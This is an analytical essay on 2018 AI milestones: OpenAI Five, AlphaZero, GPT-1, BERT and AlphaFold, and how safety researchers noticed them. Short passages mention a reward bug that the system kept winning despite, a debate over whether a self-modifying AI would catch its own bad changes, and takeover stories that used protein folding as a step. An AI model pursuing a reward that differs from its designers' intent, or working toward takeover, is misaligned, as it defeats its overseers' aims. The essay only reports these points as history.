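Shah was particularly surprised that long-term strategy had needed no fundamentally new methods. OpenAI researchers' proposed explanation was that if a system explores well, the noise in its learning signal grows only in proportion to the length of the game. A game 100 times longer should then need about 100 times as much data, which is demanding but possible.

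Brockman drew the broader conclusion that anyone with a very hard problem and a simulator for it now had a practical path to solving it, though someone still had to show this in the real world. Shah agreed that the result pushed the boundary on generality, but said the approach also required a way to explore and frequent rewards. The final paper makes a narrower claim, limited to zero-sum contests between two teams that can be simulated in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. OpenAI had one success outside games, a robotic hand that learned to turn a block in simulation and could then turn a physical one, but acknowledged that collecting so much experience can be impractical without a simulator.

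The code that beat amateur players contained serious bugs, including one that heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25. Shah called this "not encouraging for safety", and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI research closely, also found it troubling. A system can evidently perform well even when its reward differs from what its designers intended.

In the same month, though, Shah drew a more reassuring conclusion from the bug. Some researchers thought that an AI improving its own code would have to prove each change safe in advance. Shah replied that a bad change would probably just make the system worse at its task, and that the system could then notice the problem and undo the change. The Dota bug is better evidence that a bad change would hurt performance than that the system would notice and undo it, because OpenAI's team had overlooked the bug while the system was winning.

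Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, was impressed that OpenAI Five could carry out long plans without the lookahead search that AlphaGo used. But in *Thoughts on Esport AIs*, written in July 2018, he suggested that Dota might be easier than people thought. Fast, precise play and a few dozen memorised patterns might be enough to win. He argued that the system could follow good plans but didn't do the planning itself. The training process had found the plans, much as evolution equips animals with behaviour they don't understand. He therefore predicted that even if OpenAI Five beat professionals, someone would find a strange strategy to beat it once the public could play against it.

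Ngo thought this would be good news for safety in the short and medium term, because agents could far outperform people at a task and still fail in unfamiliar surroundings. He also thought that systems might quickly become good at planning once researchers learned how to train planning itself. He guessed that this would take decades if it required better networks.

The public games only partly confirmed his prediction. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten of them. Ten wins are hard to explain by luck, so that team had probably found a weakness, but almost nobody else did. OpenAI's 99.4% success rate includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, but without them it is still 99.0%. Ngo's guess of decades looks much too long, since by 2024 developers were training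 language models to reason through problems step by step.

Shah had underestimated OpenAI Five twice before the August benchmark, and afterwards he published what he had expected this time:

| Expectation | Probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI would give the humans some limited choice of heroes | 80% | Correct |
| The system would not be able to choose heroes using PPO alone | 60% | Probably correct; OpenAI used a search program |
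| The humans would win the third game, after the hostile choice of heroes | 70% | Correct |

The Brier score, the usual measure of such forecasts, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Here it is (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.10, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. That's good, but three forecasts published after the event are weak evidence of skill. The second is also debatable, because using a search program doesn't show that PPO would have failed. Shah's 70% guess about professionals handing over the fights remains untested.

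### AlphaZero and what was new in 2018

AlphaZero also learned by self-play, but it searched ahead before every move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described this loop:

1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
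2. A search explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, and that it has tried less often. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends with a result, *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to π.

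The last step minimises (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖², where the final term keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. Because the search looks further ahead than the network can, π is usually better than p. The network learns to imitate the search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

DeepMind had published this method and its first results in December 2017. The article in *Science* a year later added larger and fairer tests, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, summarised:

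| Game and opponent | Preprint, 2017 (100 games each) | *Science*, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Won 91.2% |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | Won 61% |

In the first chess match, each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't spend longer on difficult positions. In the second, Stockfish had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and as many processor cores as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish, and McGourty (2018) reported in *AlphaZero really is that good* that it won even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. The new tests settled how strong AlphaZero was, but the breakthrough is better dated to 2017.

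AlphaZero was general in a limited sense. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls it the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and AlphaZero needed each game's exact rules to search ahead. DeepMind thought the method might work for any game without hidden information, a category that excludes Dota. It also acknowledged that AI systems often failed when a task changed slightly.

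AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. The same work would take one chip more than two years. In June, Gwern had drawn the safety lesson from OpenAI Five that running many copies at once can produce big jumps in ability in very little calendar time.

By the end of the year, Gwern wrote in *2018 News* that nobody was surprised any more when a computer mastered chess or Go. People could still be surprised by details, such as computers mastering Go about ten years earlier than many had predicted, or one design working for several games. Dota was more surprising because it combined quick reactions and teamwork with long-term strategy. OpenAI Five was therefore the more informative result for someone updating their timelines in 2018.

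### Learning from people first

In July 2018 Shah wrote that he might be more excited by a system that learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. PPO needed so much experience that it could work on its own only with a simulator, whereas a method that began with human data might extend to tasks without one. But he also thought a system that learned from human Dota games would be at least partly specific to Dota, and he doubted that dependence on human data would lead to general intelligence.

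The game results gave Shah reason for doubt, because AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the original AlphaGo without any human games. Yet developers of today's leading models follow the order he preferred. They pre-train a model on mostly human text, then use reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This second stage has become a major use of compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling up this later training on a smaller model. OpenAI Five had begun with 256 GPUs. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra, in 2026, was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000.

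Human data helped with the exploration that had made Dota so difficult. A model trained on many solutions will sometimes solve a new problem on its first attempts, so it can learn even when only the right answer is rewarded. The automatic checker does part of the job of Brockman's simulator. When Shah worried that human data would tie a system to one task, he didn't account for training on text about almost everything. His doubt about general intelligence is harder to settle, because these models need human data to get started but no longer learn from it alone.

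## How much notice did GPT-1, BERT and AlphaFold get, and why?

OpenAI began pre-training on text, the first half of today's usual training method, with GPT-1, which it released on 11 June 2018. Safety commentators wrote much less about GPT-1 than about OpenAI Five, the Dota system OpenAI announced two weeks later. They also wrote little about BERT in October. AlphaFold drew more comment in December, much of it from biologists.

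### How GPT-1 and BERT learned from text

Most language programs of the time learned a single task from examples that people had labelled, such as pairs of sentences marked as agreeing or contradicting each other. Labels are expensive, so many of the datasets were small. GPT-1 learned in two stages:

1. In pre-training, a transformer went through a few thousand books and predicted each word from the words before it. The book itself supplied the right answer, so nobody had to label anything.
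2. In fine-tuning, OpenAI trained the same network a little further on labelled examples of one task, with very few changes to its design.

Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to maximise the sum of log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁; θ) over all the words in a passage, where P is the probability the network assigns to the actual next word. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and processed passages of up to 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

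The announcement from OpenAI compared GPT-1 with the previous best system on 14 tests. GPT-1 won on 11 of them. These are some of the results, with the overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks:

| Test | Task | Previous best | GPT-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROCStories | Choose the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 71.2 | 78.6 |
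| RACE | Answer questions about a passage | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| RTE | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| GLUE | Overall score | 68.9 | 72.8 |

OpenAI was most excited about the first three because they seemed to require knowledge of the world. It thought GPT-1 had acquired most of its ability to do them in pre-training.

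GPT-1 could also do a few tasks, usually badly, without any fine-tuning. To classify a film review as favourable or unfavourable, OpenAI added the word "very" after it and checked whether the network gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. This was right about 80% of the time, similar to classic methods. On question answering, a simple program that looked for matching words still did better. But results on many tasks improved steadily as the network got better at predicting text, which was an early sign of how people would later use language models.

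BERT, by Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google, was also a transformer that learned from unlabelled text before fine-tuning. Google hid about 15% of the words and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 predicted each word only from those before it. In "he broke his ___ when he dropped a hammer on his foot", BERT could use the second half of the sentence, which helps a lot.

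The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters and scored 80.5 on GLUE. That was 7.7 points above GPT-1, about twice the gain GPT-1 had made over its predecessor. But BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so it wasn't naturally suited to writing text. GPT-1's design could continue any passage, which became much more important once models were good enough to answer requests.

### Would the compute chart have picked them out?

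OpenAI estimated GPT-1's training compute from its hardware, as it had done for AlexNet:

8 GPUs × 30 days × 0.012 petaflop/s × 0.33 ≈ 0.95 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI reports that training GPT-1 took 0.96 petaflop/s-days of compute. The BERT figure below is a rough estimate by the same method, based on four days of training on 16 of Google's Cloud TPUs.

| System | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
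| --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 0.96 |
| AlphaFold | a little over 1 |
| BERT | 3–4 |
| OpenAI Five, August 2018 | 35 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1,860 |

Anyone who used OpenAI's chart of training compute to find the important systems of 2018 would have missed the three most important, GPT-1, BERT and AlphaFold. The chart's trend line passed GPT-1's level of compute in late 2014.

But GPT-1's low position also meant the method had a lot of room to grow. OpenAI said it had used one ordinary machine and about five gigabytes of text, and expected significant improvement from more of both. A reader who combined this with "AI and Compute", published the month before, could have worked out that OpenAI could use more than 1,900 times GPT-1's compute before setting a compute record. Brockman seems to have made the connection, since he mentioned unlabelled books in his testimony to Congress 15 days after GPT-1's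 release.

Within two years of GPT-1, OpenAI trained GPT-3 using 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 3,800 times as much. That works out to a doubling every two months, which is faster than the well-known trend line for training compute.

### AlphaFold and the protein-folding contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested these predictions every two years. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently determined, and submit predictions without seeing the answers. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Dynamically Typed's *DeepMind's structural biology breakthrough with AlphaFold 2* says that predictions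 scoring 90 are competitive with experimental results.

AlphaFold made its predictions in four steps:

1. It compared the protein with related proteins. If two amino acids tend to change together over the course of evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape.
2. A neural network used these patterns to estimate how far apart each pair of amino acids was. It gave a probability for each of many distance ranges.
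3. AlphaFold turned the probabilities into a score, *V*, for any proposed shape. In outline, V = −Σ log [p(dᵢⱼ) / p₀(dᵢⱼ)] + physical terms. Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids *i* and *j*, *p* is the network's probability for it, and *p₀* is a baseline that corrects for distances that are common in proteins generally.
4. Starting from a rough shape, it made many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowered *V*.

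*AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered the contest himself, explained what was new about DeepMind's method. Most earlier programs predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact, then passed the answer to elaborate folding software. DeepMind had also tried more elaborate methods, but discovered halfway through the contest that simple adjustment worked well enough. Jinbo Xu had independently started predicting distances too, but used only the likeliest distance for each pair and threw away the other probabilities.

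AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 proteins in the hardest category, and the runner-up did so for three, according to a Guardian report reposted as *deepmind is now predicting molecular* (2018). Counting first places exaggerates the gap between them. The best average score in this category rose from about 40 in the previous contest to about 58. AlQuraishi calculated that this was 1.8 times the usual recent gain, and that the runner-up had made one usual gain, which would put its score at roughly 50.

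*Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, by the pseudonymous blogger automatic-ally (2018), used AlQuraishi's analysis to ask whether AlphaFold was really a breakthrough. The blogger noted that about two more gains of the same size would bring the score close to 100, but that on a stricter measure of accuracy AlphaFold had raised the score only from 27 to 40. Like AlQuraishi, the blogger concluded that much remained unsolved. Designing a drug requires knowing the structure of parts of a protein to within about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), and AlQuraishi wasn't sure that the contest had shown any progress toward that accuracy.

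AlQuraishi thought that if the trend continued, the average score would reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years. He would count that as solving the problem of a protein's overall shape, but he saw no real reason to expect it without new ideas. DeepMind reached that level at the next contest, in November 2020, with AlphaFold 2, a system largely redesigned around new ideas. Its median score was 92.4 across all proteins and 87 in the hardest category.

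Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. AlphaFold 3, released the same year, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs.

### What safety researchers wrote at the time

Shah's newsletter is the best weekly record of what one well-informed safety researcher considered worth discussing. Each issue began with a few highlights, followed by shorter summaries, often with his opinion, and many papers listed only by title.

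| Result | Coverage in the Alignment Newsletter |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | Title only, under "Deep learning" (#11, 18 June) |
| OpenAI Five | Lead item (#13, 2 July) |
| BERT | Title only, under "Miscellaneous (AI)" (#28, 15 October) |
| AlphaZero's full paper | Summary, outside the highlights (December) |
| AlphaFold | Summary and opinion, outside the highlights (December) |
| AlphaStar | Highlight (early 2019) |

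Shah gave no opinion of GPT-1 in *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018) or of BERT in *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018). His comment on AlphaFold, in *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues* (2018), was technical. He thought deep learning was particularly well suited to tasks like AlphaFold's, in which a network learns rules of thumb that guide a conventional search. He didn't discuss what AlphaFold implied for timelines.

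This was one person's newsletter, mainly about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. A bare title doesn't mean that Shah thought a paper unimportant, let alone that the whole field did. But there is also little about these systems in other safety writing from that year. A long review of the year's safety research, published in December to help donors choose between organisations, discussed OpenAI's compute measurement but not GPT-1, BERT or OpenAI Five. That omission is weak evidence, because the review covered safety work rather than new capabilities. It did give AlphaFold two sentences, because safety writers had used protein folding since at least 2001 as a step in stories about how a self-improving AI might take over the world, although people eventually took that step with a specialised program that couldn't improve itself.

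Gwern came closest to spotting the larger change, writing in a look back on 2018 that the deep learning revolution had reached language and crediting larger networks and more compute. His list of the year's best AI links included BERT but not GPT-1 or AlphaFold. Outside the safety field, the machine-learning newsletter *NeurIPS 2018; The nature of research* (2018) listed image generation, protein folding and reinforcement learning as the areas of major advance, and mentioned language separately for its many papers and articles.

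### When attention turned to language models

GPT-2, announced in February 2019, was the first of OpenAI's language models to attract wide public attention. It could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI at first withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model improves with more compute, data and parameters. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the model's prediction error by roughly a tenth, and this held over many orders of magnitude. GPT-3 followed in May with 175 billion parameters. It could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no fine-tuning.

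The issue titles in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* suggest that language models began to get more attention in 2020. Descriptive titles started with #54, in spring 2019, and none of the 31 from #54 to #84 mentioned language models. The title of #85 then mentioned "a surprisingly good chatbot", #87's was about what would happen as deep learning scaled further, and #102's listed GPT-3 first. Titles cover only an issue's main items, so Shah may well have discussed language models earlier.

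Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, complained that researchers had shown remarkably little interest even in GPT-3. He remembered GPT-1 as "interestingly useful pretraining". He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him, because he had expected the gains from scale to be shrinking by then.

### Why the notice was uneven

The main reason is probably the field's interest in agents. An agent is a system that acts to achieve goals, and much safety research at the time was about what an agent with the wrong goal might do. OpenAI Five was an agent, while GPT-1 only predicted words. Issue #11 listed GPT-1 by title, and its first highlight was a method for training an agent to follow instructions in a five-by-five grid of coloured shapes. Issue #28 came out in the week when BERT set new records for answering questions. It listed BERT by title but summarised a program that used reinforcement learning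 to reword questions for a question-answering system. That program began 99.8% of its rewordings with "what is name". Shah liked it because it showed how poorly such systems understood questions. So he did cover language research when it involved an agent.

Modest compute is a weaker explanation for why GPT-1 got little notice, because AlphaFold used about as little and still got a summary. OpenAI Five also used far less compute than AlphaGo Zero, yet it was the lead item in an issue.

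The way laboratories presented their results also mattered. A match against professional players is easy to understand, but it takes some expertise to see why 3.9 extra points on GLUE might be important. AlphaFold had a contest to win and DeepMind's publicity behind it. AlQuraishi was certain that an academic group with the same result wouldn't have made the same headlines, since the previous contest had seen a gain of about the same size and received hardly any press.

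GPT-1 was harder to single out in June 2018 than it seems in hindsight. OpenAI acknowledged the influence of ULMFiT and ELMo, two recent systems that also learned from unlabelled text before they learned a task. A reader would have had to guess that a transformer trained to predict the next word would scale better than its rivals, and four months later BERT's scores seemed to show that filling in blanks was the better method. It was much easier to see that pre-training in general was starting to work, since several groups had already reported large gains from it.
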